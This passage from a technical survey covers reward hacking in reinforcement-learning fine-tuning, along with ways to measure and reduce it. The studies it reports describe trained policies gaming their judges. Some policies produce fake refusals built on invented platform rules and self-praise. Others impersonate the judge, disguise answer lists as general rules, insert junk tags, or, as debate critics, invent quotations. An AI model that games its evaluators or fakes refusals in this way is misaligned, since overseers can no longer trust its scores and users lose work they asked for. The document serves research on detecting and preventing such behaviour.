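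This evidence is a few example images, which don't show that AlignProp and DDPO exploit different errors. The paper plots the scores of other preference models against the training score. TDPO, the paper's own policy-gradient method, does better than both AlignProp and DDPO in this comparison, but the paper doesn't say which of those two does worse.

The same plots show that the estimator is only one influence. DDPO normally makes 2 updates for each batch of images. With 100 smaller updates but the same judge and type of estimator, it learned faster, but the other preference models rated its images worse at a given training score.

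Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, matched scores more systematically by training each generator until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, and then measured 12 other qualities. None of their methods backpropagates through the judge. (By "backpropagating" the reward, they mean giving the final score to every denoising step.) FID still ranged from 49 to 101, so methods that never use the judge's gradient can differ in FID by a factor of two at nearly the same score. Someone comparing one method that uses the gradient with one that doesn't could easily attribute a difference like this to the estimator.

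The two papers also report conflicting results for TDPO. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, TDPO kept a better ImageReward score than DDPO as the aesthetic score rose. In Yan and colleagues' table, the ImageReward score was 0.92 before training, 0.90 after DDPO and 0.68 after TDPO. The generators and target scores differed slightly, and each paper's own method scored best, so neither ranking is very reliable.

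### Comparing at the same KL

We have not yet found a comparison of the two kinds of training at equal KL, though one may exist. Lee and colleagues plot the judge's score against KL for several methods, but compare each only with others of its own kind. They improved methods of both kinds and report that exploitation was no more aggressive than before in their auxiliary tests, but that the improved methods don't eliminate it.

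Such a comparison is feasible because pathwise training can include a KL penalty, as in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025). Researchers have to match the measured KL of the two runs rather than just the penalty strength, because the same strength can affect models differently. Jena and colleagues trained two generators with DRaFT against PickScore, a preference model. One gave good images at a strength of 10, while the other broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Even with matched KL, the comparison can mislead, because a noisy estimator moves the policy partly in random directions, which increases the KL without raising the judge's score. The policy-gradient run might therefore look safer only because it had optimised the score less.

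A convincing test would train the same generator against the same judge with each estimator, save many intermediate versions, and match them between the two runs, first by the judge's score and then by KL. People would then need to examine the images for specific flaws. Otherwise, the test could show that one method's images are worse overall, but not that the two methods exploit different errors.

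### Fine detail and content

Gradient-based and policy-gradient methods should also exploit different errors because they emphasize different denoising steps. Lee and colleagues point out that common gradient-based methods give little weight to the early steps, where the image is mostly noise and their estimates are badly biased. Policy-gradient estimates are noisiest at the late steps, so newer versions of those methods give the late steps less weight. Jena and colleagues found that early steps decide which broad kind of image emerges, while late steps add fine detail. Gradient-based training should therefore exploit a judge's errors about texture and detail more quickly, while policy-gradient training should be relatively better at exploiting errors about content, such as miscounted objects.

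ReFL's high-frequency noise fits this prediction. So does Lee and colleagues' observation that several gradient-based methods did well with judges that scored attractiveness, but did much worse when the images also had to match demanding prompts. Over-saturated colours under GRPO fit it less well, because they are not an error of content. The difference comes from how developers weight the steps, so they can change it. When Lee and colleagues gave the early steps more weight and used the judge's gradient at the finished image, gradient-based training improved considerably faster on the demanding prompts.

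### Judges without a gradient

A judge can be exploited even if it has no usable gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that many defences of image classifiers seemed strong mainly because they made gradients unusable, and that the classifiers remained easy to fool. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judges returned only accept or reject, and the policy still learned to exploit most of them.

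## Measuring exploitation during training

A rising score looks the same whether the policy is getting better or exploiting the judge. Monitoring a surrogate can't reveal the judge's errors. To estimate them, developers need a reference judge. It should be stronger than the training judge or independent of it, and its scores must never be used to reward the policy.

### The procedure

1. Choose the reference judge before training and set aside a few hundred test prompts. Developers who choose it afterwards may pick an evaluator that happens to like the finished policy. Have people label a sample of answers too, to find out how often the reference judge is right.
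2. Save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals, starting before the first update. Let every checkpoint answer the same test prompts, and score the same answers with both judges.
3. Collect the newly accepted answers, where the training judge rejected the previous checkpoint's answer to the same prompt but accepts the current one. Calculate what share of them the reference judge rejects.
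4. Read some high-scoring answers from early, middle and late checkpoints, even if the scores look fine.
5. Write down a stopping rule before training, and follow it.

Suppose the average scores develop like this (the numbers are invented):

| Step | Training judge | Reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

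One possible rule is to stop training when the reference score has set no new high for two consecutive checkpoints while the training judge's score kept rising, and return to the checkpoint with the highest reference score. Here the developers would stop at step 400 and keep the policy from step 200. As with a surrogate, the growth of the gap between the two judges' scores (here from 0.05 to 0.32) matters rather than its size, because the reference judge may be stricter from the start.

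The rule requires two checkpoints because the averages are noisy. With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a margin of error of about 0.035 (two standard errors), so the fall from 0.50 to 0.48 is weak evidence by itself.

### The exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, turned the third step into a precise measure. Their training judge grades each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the judge credits, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

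The reference judge is a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel grades the same answers using the same rubrics and instructions, so any disagreement comes from the judges, not the rubric.

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge rejected it in the previous checkpoint's answer and accepts it now. The checkpoints are 25 training iterations apart. Then

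exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Here is an invented example for one question about treating a fever:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before → now | Reference judges accepting it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable medicine | 5 | yes → yes | 3 of 3 |
| States the maximum dose | 4 | no → yes | 3 of 3 |
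| Warns about alcohol and liver disease | 3 | no → yes | 0 of 3 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | no → yes | 1 of 3 |
| Asks about the patient's age | 1 | no → no | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The warning is the only one that all three reference judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 5/9, or 56%. The real measure adds up the weights over 300 questions before dividing.

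The rate would be above zero even if the policy had stopped changing, because the policy would still word each answer differently and the judge's mistakes would turn some rejections into credits. A rise in the rate is therefore more informative than its level. The rate can also rise when valid new credits become rarer, even if wrong ones don't become more common, so developers should plot the number of each as well as the ratio.

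### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger and more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows each judge's agreement with the panel's majority on the untrained policy's answers and the exploitation rate during training.

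| Training judge | Field | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. The 83% agreement is an average over all criteria in ordinary answers, but by the end of the medical run, all three reference judges rejected about two thirds of the credit the policy was newly getting.

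The medical runs with larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but they didn't exploit the weak judge any less. Each setting had only one training run, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain, falling to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The fall is small, but it happened on different questions and with a different grading model, GPT-4.1, so it isn't an artefact of the panel.

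Most of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit followed a few patterns. In 36% of about 53,000 cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them, such as a warning that mentions alcohol but not liver disease. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea in place of the specific one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A language model sorted the cases, so the percentages are approximate.

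### How good is the reference panel?

To check the panel, Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members' judgments with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F₁ scores for "met" and "not met". The three reference models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

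GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1. By this measure it was as accurate as the models that checked it, so some of the 15–28% of credits they rejected may have been correct. The paper describes its exploitation rates as lower bounds because a wrong credit counts only if all three models reject it. But the rates are lower bounds only if the three models seldom make the same mistake. The experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models, and nobody checked the panel against expert marks on the trained policies' answers, where its accuracy matters most.

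### A measure that needs no reference judge

The panel requires three calls to expensive models for each answer. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own log-probabilities:

1. Put the rubric into the policy's instructions and let it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token of these answers with the rubric in the instructions.
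3. Compute it again for the same answers without the rubric, as in training.
4. Subtract the value with the rubric from the value without it.

For example, if the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.5. If the average without the rubric later rises to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between answering with the rubric and answering without it.

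The gap can reveal exploitation because satisfying the rubric and satisfying a careless judge are different skills. When the policy starts learning only to satisfy the judge, answers that follow the rubric stop becoming more likely. In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving around the middle of training, while the judge's own score kept rising until the end or close to it.

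The gap worked well as a stopping rule for all three policy sizes in the medical runs with the weak judge. The checkpoint where the gap was closest to zero had a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, while the checkpoint with the highest training score was 0.45% to 1.81% below. These differences are all small, so the choice of when to stop had little effect on the panel score in these runs.

The gap depends on the policy already being able to follow a rubric it can see. The policy could do this in medicine, where the panel scored answers written with the rubric at 0.81 on average, far above the answers any checkpoint wrote without it. The gap also doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

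### What the rubric leaves out

Since the panel used the training rubric, it would have missed any fault that the rubric didn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and had the same three models compare its answers with the untrained policy's, once with the rubric and once without. The models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% without it.

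The models without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on whether statements were true or something undesirable was absent. The policy learned to write answers 2.8 times as long, with more claims and more false ones. With the weak judge, answers became 4.1 times as long and overall quality fell further.

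However, the instructions for the comparison without a rubric told the models to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This probably strengthened the preference for the untrained policy. The ratings also come from language models, and the paper reports no human comparison of the answers. Even so, a preference that reverses when the rubric is removed is a good reason to include at least one evaluation that doesn't use the training rubric.

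### When the reference judge is fooled too

All of this assumes that the reference judge rejects what the training judge wrongly accepts. That assumption failed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. The researchers then used GRPO to train policies against each judge for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

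With the judges that didn't reason, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose. The reference score climbed slowly until around step 700 to 1,000 and then rose sharply.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B and found that it was refusing to answer, although these curves alone would have suggested that the reasoning judges had solved the problem. When asked for an essay about good habits, the policy wrote that the platform's rules forbade such essays. It then wrote a marker that supposedly ended the response, added a favorable assessment of the refusal, and made up a rule that banned the request. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They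 rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, but the judge still gave high scores.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a similar strategy and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show that judges from other companies would give the same outputs high scores. The policies trained from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

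A likely reason for the failure is that the reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The table compares several training judges by their agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
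| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons, not trained on the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| Qwen3-4B, reasons, trained on the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons, trained on the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

As with Lyu and colleagues' judges, performance on ordinary answers didn't predict the outcome of training. Policies trained against the small judge with an agreement of 85.9 scored well with the reference judge, while those trained against the larger judge with 89.7 did not. Learning the reference judge's reasoning may have led the training judge to make the same mistakes, so that outputs that exploited one also exploited the other. A reference judge is therefore a better check if it comes from a different model family and has supplied no labels or reasoning to the training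 judge.

A stopping rule based on the gap between the two scores would never have stopped this run. Reading a few outputs would have revealed the exploitation, especially after the sudden rise. Tracking simple features such as refusals and answer length at each checkpoint takes almost no effort and would probably also have revealed it.

### Rule-based checkers that test too little

When the checker is rule-based, developers can sometimes use an exact test instead of the reference judge. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists some trains, with their cars and whether they are going east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

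The checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and tests whether every train gets the right direction. It doesn't compare the rule with a correct one, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The test works only if anything that labels the given trains correctly is a general rule. Some models listed the answers, "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", and passed. Others used the cars' individual names to disguise the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it contains car 0_1 or car 10_1".

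To expose this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, kept their colours and other properties the same, and ran the checker again on the same answer. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An answer that passes the original test and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
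|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B (longer reinforcement learning) | 13 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral-3 models | 0 |

These shortcuts can badly distort results. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule in 3% of cases and used a shortcut in another 74%. The original checker would have scored it at about 77%, above the 50% that GPT-5 solved properly.

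The paper attributes the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, because no model without such training used them. The comparison can't prove this, since the paper only presumes how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models with such training used no shortcuts. A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model twice for about 500 steps, once with each checker. With the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the score on renamed puzzles was the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

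Renaming detects only shortcuts that rely on names. A model could instead list the exact combination of colours and lengths for each eastbound train, and this list would still work after the renaming. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many such lists. The equivalent for code is to run the program on inputs that aren't in the training tests.

Many checkers combine fixed rules with a language model, and the policy may then exploit only the language model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case from Meta. The checker, built for assistants that operate simulated phone apps, tests details such as email addresses exactly but uses a language model to assess the wording of messages. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, the policy began to send messages full of increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the language model accepted them.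 Adding a check of the message's style stopped this. The checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. But those attempts came from agents doing the benchmark, and a policy trained against the checker may find errors in it that those attempts didn't reveal.

### Testing detectors on a known flaw

To evaluate a method for detecting exploitation, researchers need training runs in which they know when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) creates such runs by deliberately adding a flaw to the judge. One language model grades the answer against a rubric. A second adds 0.5 to the score if it finds a particular feature, such as self-praise. The policy receives only the sum, but the researchers record both parts.

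They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, instruction following and medical questions, and tested four features on each: certain words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both exceeded set thresholds. Because any single choice of thresholds is arbitrary, they fixed 12 combinations in advance and used the most common result.

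The policy's abilities declined, but not every benchmark showed it. After training on instruction following with the self-praise bonus, the policy's score on IFBench, an instruction-following test, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Training without a bonus raised it to 33.3. On an earlier version of Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as judge, the score of the policy trained with the bonus rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. The reference evaluation should therefore cover the task that the policy is training on, as well as general ability.

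Wang and colleagues then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores in the training log, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to find a suspicious pattern, measures how common the pattern is at various training steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. Developers can do the same by hand. The table shows the detector's estimates using the better of two underlying models.

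| Feature | Task | Start of exploitation (range over thresholds) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Certain words | Medicine | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Friendly tone | Medicine | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Self-praise | Medicine | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

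Four of the six estimates fall within the range, and the other two are five and six steps early. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs also detected exploitation in every run but were less accurate about when it began. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 steps separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. The detector cost about five cents per run.

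These results are encouraging, but they come from easy conditions. All six runs contained exploitation, so they can't be used to estimate how often the detector would raise a false alarm about a healthy run. The detector also had the complete log, including late answers where the pattern was obvious. Developers don't have those answers while training is under way. The added flaws also reward features that are easy to see in the text. The detector might miss a policy that learns to satisfy only half of each criterion, as in the Scale AI runs, because such answers don't have to share any phrase or format.

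## Reducing exploitation

When a policy exploits its judge, developers can constrain the policy, repair the judge, or train an opponent to look for faults in each answer. Depending on the method, this requires anything from an extra line of code to three times the computing power.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty takes little compute, because it only requires running the starting model on each output. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge, since it limits the damage from a flawed judge but doesn't correct the judge.

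Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image generators with and without the penalty. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once the runs reached similar rewards, their images showed similar exploitation, typically missing backgrounds or endlessly repeated styles. They conclude, from qualitative evidence only, that the penalty mainly delays exploitation. Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't prevent exploitation in their language-model experiments.

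The penalty can still make a large difference to the final policy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The judge was either a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer or a rule-based checker. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

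| Training | Language-model judge, 0.5B policy | Language-model judge, 1.5B policy | Rule-based checker, 0.5B policy | Rule-based checker, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a KL penalty, the policies learned to confuse the language-model judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger policy ended up almost unable to solve the problems, but with the penalty it stayed well above its starting accuracy. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues, who compared runs at similar rewards, because a penalised run may never reach the reward at which exploitation takes over. The last two columns show that when the checker is accurate, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's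 accuracy by eight points.

The penalty preserves the starting model's ratio between equally scored outputs, so whether it helps also depends on that model. If the starting model solves 37% of the problems and uses an exploit in 0.01% of its answers, correct answers outnumber exploits 3,700 to 1, and preserving that ratio protects well against the exploit. If exploits are common from the start, the penalty preserves those too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a setting where training without the penalty made the exploit rarer. A strong KL penalty undid this and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

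Early stopping limits how far training moves the policy without changing the objective, but it gives up whatever the policy might still have learned. Choosing when to stop requires evidence from a source other than the training judge, because quality can begin to fall before the judge's score levels off (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table, lets the policy move far but steers it away from places where the score is sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Training maximises

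average J − γ · ‖gradient of average J‖²

where γ sets the strength. The idea is that an exploit often depends on exact formatting, so a slight change to the policy breaks it. To estimate the extra term, the program computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

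Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour an exploit whose score is not sensitive in this way, though they know of no such judge. The judge in the earlier three-answer example is one, because once it accepts 99% of the answers, the gradient is close to zero, although nearly all the accepted answers are wrong. The size of the gradient therefore can't serve as the only alarm, but it is useful to log, since it rose when exploitation began in their unregularised run against the language-model judge.

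### Penalising only the doubtful outputs

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only where the judge looks unreliable. For each generated image, the method calculates the share of the batch that the image beats according to the training judge, then subtracts the average share it beats according to two other reward models. A large difference means the training judge ranks the image much higher than the other models do. Only the images with the largest differences, about 10% of the batch, receive the penalty.

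GARDO also periodically resets the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. A third component multiplies the advantage of each good image by how much it differs from its nearest neighbour in the group.

The table shows results after 2,000 training steps with GenEval as the judge. GenEval is a benchmark for objects, counts and colours. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

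| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO and the runs without a penalty reached practically the same GenEval score, which makes them the most informative comparison. GARDO's HPSv3 score was about 2.5 points higher, and most of that difference remained without the diversity component. The ordinary penalty gave the best HPSv3 score but a much lower GenEval score, so less optimisation may explain its advantage.

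GARDO didn't remove the side effects entirely, since its HPSv3 score was still below the starting model's. It did better with text rendering as the judge, reaching 0.92 after 600 steps, compared with 0.93 without a penalty and 0.86 with the ordinary penalty. Its HPSv3 score of 9.75 was about the same as before training. The method can't flag an exploit that the two other reward models also score highly, and it only works for tasks where such models exist.

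### Patching a known flaw

If developers know how the policy exploits the judge, they can write a rule that gives such outputs a reward of 0. This adds almost no overhead, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that a hard constraint can remove an exploit more directly than a penalty on how far the policy moves. The style check that Froger and colleagues added to their checker worked this way.

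A rule in code is safer than a warning in a language-model judge's instructions. After policies in a preliminary experiment tried to fool the judge, Liu and colleagues added a rule and special markers to its instructions before their main runs, but the refusal trick still worked. A program that deletes everything after a fake end-of-response marker doesn't depend on the judge resisting the trick, although the policy may find a different marker.

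Blocking one exploit can also clear the way for the next, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' runs. After each patch, developers should therefore repeat the audit:

1. Test whether the patched judge accepts the other known patterns.
2. Sample new outputs from the current policy, because training has changed how often it produces each pattern.
3. Recalculate exposure and look at the pattern that now comes first.
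4. Run the new rule on a few hundred outputs that people consider good, to check that it doesn't reject them.

### Training the judge on bad answers it accepts

Patching requires someone to find the flaw first. In *RRPO*, the developers made an emotion classifier more robust by perturbing its internal representation. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a language model to write complete answers that fool the judge. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise bad answers. With R₁ for the score from the judge under attack and R₂ for the second model's score,

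attacker's reward = R₁ − λ · R₂

where λ is about 10. This applies only if R₁ is above the average score of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. It therefore looks for answers that the judge likes and the other model strongly dislikes.

Bukharin and colleagues pair about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, label the ordinary ones as better, add the pairs to the judge's training data, and retrain it from scratch. They then attack the new judge. After two rounds of this process, the attacks no longer work.

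The attacks were very effective against three leading reward models of the time. People agreed that the answer the judge scored higher was actually worse in 100% of the sampled pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, and in 83% and 79% for two NVIDIA models. One judge rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Automatic audits can badly underestimate the problem. A large Llama model used as a reference judge confirmed only 24% of the successes against the NVIDIA model for which people confirmed 83%.

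In the experiment with real preference data, policies trained against the repaired judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. In a synthetic experiment, the best policy improved only slightly, so the main gain is more training steps before exploitation starts. The full procedure took 672 processor-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policy worse, probably because the attacks resembled each other. The attacker also can't find an error that both reward models share, since R₂ would also be high.

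### Several judges at once

Developers can also combine several judges, hoping that an output that exploits one will not exploit the others. Whether this works depends partly on how they combine the verdicts. Suppose each judge accepts honest answers to a hard question 20% of the time, while the first accepts an exploit 90% of the time and the second accepts it 10% of the time. If the reward is the average of the two verdicts, the exploit gets 0.5 on average and honest answers get 0.2, so the policy learns the exploit. If both judges have to accept, and their verdicts on the exploit are independent, the exploit gets only 0.09. Honest answers still get 0.2 if the judges accept the same ones. But if the second judge also accepts the exploit 90% of the time, requiring both to accept hardly helps.

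Liang and colleagues trained a generator with GenEval as the only reward, and it drew the right objects but often left out the background. When they added a reward for human preferences, the generator still drew the right objects, and the scenes were richer. The added reward delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it, and they still recommend early stopping. Adding rewards also slows progress on each one. After 300 iterations, the same generator scored 0.92 on GenEval with three rewards and 0.98 with GenEval alone.

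Another approach is to train several copies of one reward model and subtract a penalty when they disagree. Bukharin and colleagues found that this disagreement barely correlates with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05), but correlates strongly with the quality of answers written to fool the judge (−0.70). Penalizing every disagreement therefore adds noise, which is a reason to act only on the most extreme cases, as GARDO does. Policies trained with Adv-RM's judge were also more stable than those trained with such an ensemble.

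It is still unclear how often different judges share errors. Attacks on one NVIDIA reward model didn't work on the other, but this was partly by design, because the search for attacks on the larger model required them to get low scores from the smaller one. But the refusal trick in Liu and colleagues' experiments worked on two OpenAI models.

### Debate before a weaker judge

An extra judge still evaluates the answer without help, whereas in debate training an opponent points out the answer's faults to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model against a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

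One copy of the policy writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong, with a limit of 50 to 150 words. The judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Both roles train the same model. In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
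|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the accuracy gap between the judge-only run and training on true answers. That gain was only two points, and the critic was more useful after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the true answers less and less. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. When to stop training therefore matters less in tasks where nobody can measure accuracy.

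The judge-only policy learned to impersonate the judge, or an imaginary critic, inside its solutions. It did this in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them later. These tricks didn't appear in solutions from late in debate training.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. A single critique protected this weaker judge less, but letting the solver answer the critique raised accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a critic. The extra turn made no difference with the normal judge.

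In debate, the critic can fool the judge too. Without a word limit, critiques grew longer and won on almost all problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed in those runs. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and against the weakened judge it invented quotations. Users never see the critiques, since developers keep only the solver's first answer. The 150-word limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error. Training was slower because only half of each batch taught the policy to solve problems and the learning rate had to be four times lower.

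A critic can't help with a fault it doesn't recognise, and a critic made from the same model may share the solver's misconceptions. A critic that does recognise the fault may still struggle to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the true answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but only slowly learned to convince the judge of the truth. Their judge also ruled only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning should still win. The experiment also doesn't show what happens in tasks such as essay writing, which have no true answer to settle the argument. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent study of debate in which accuracy rose but the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse.

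### A critic that has to be right

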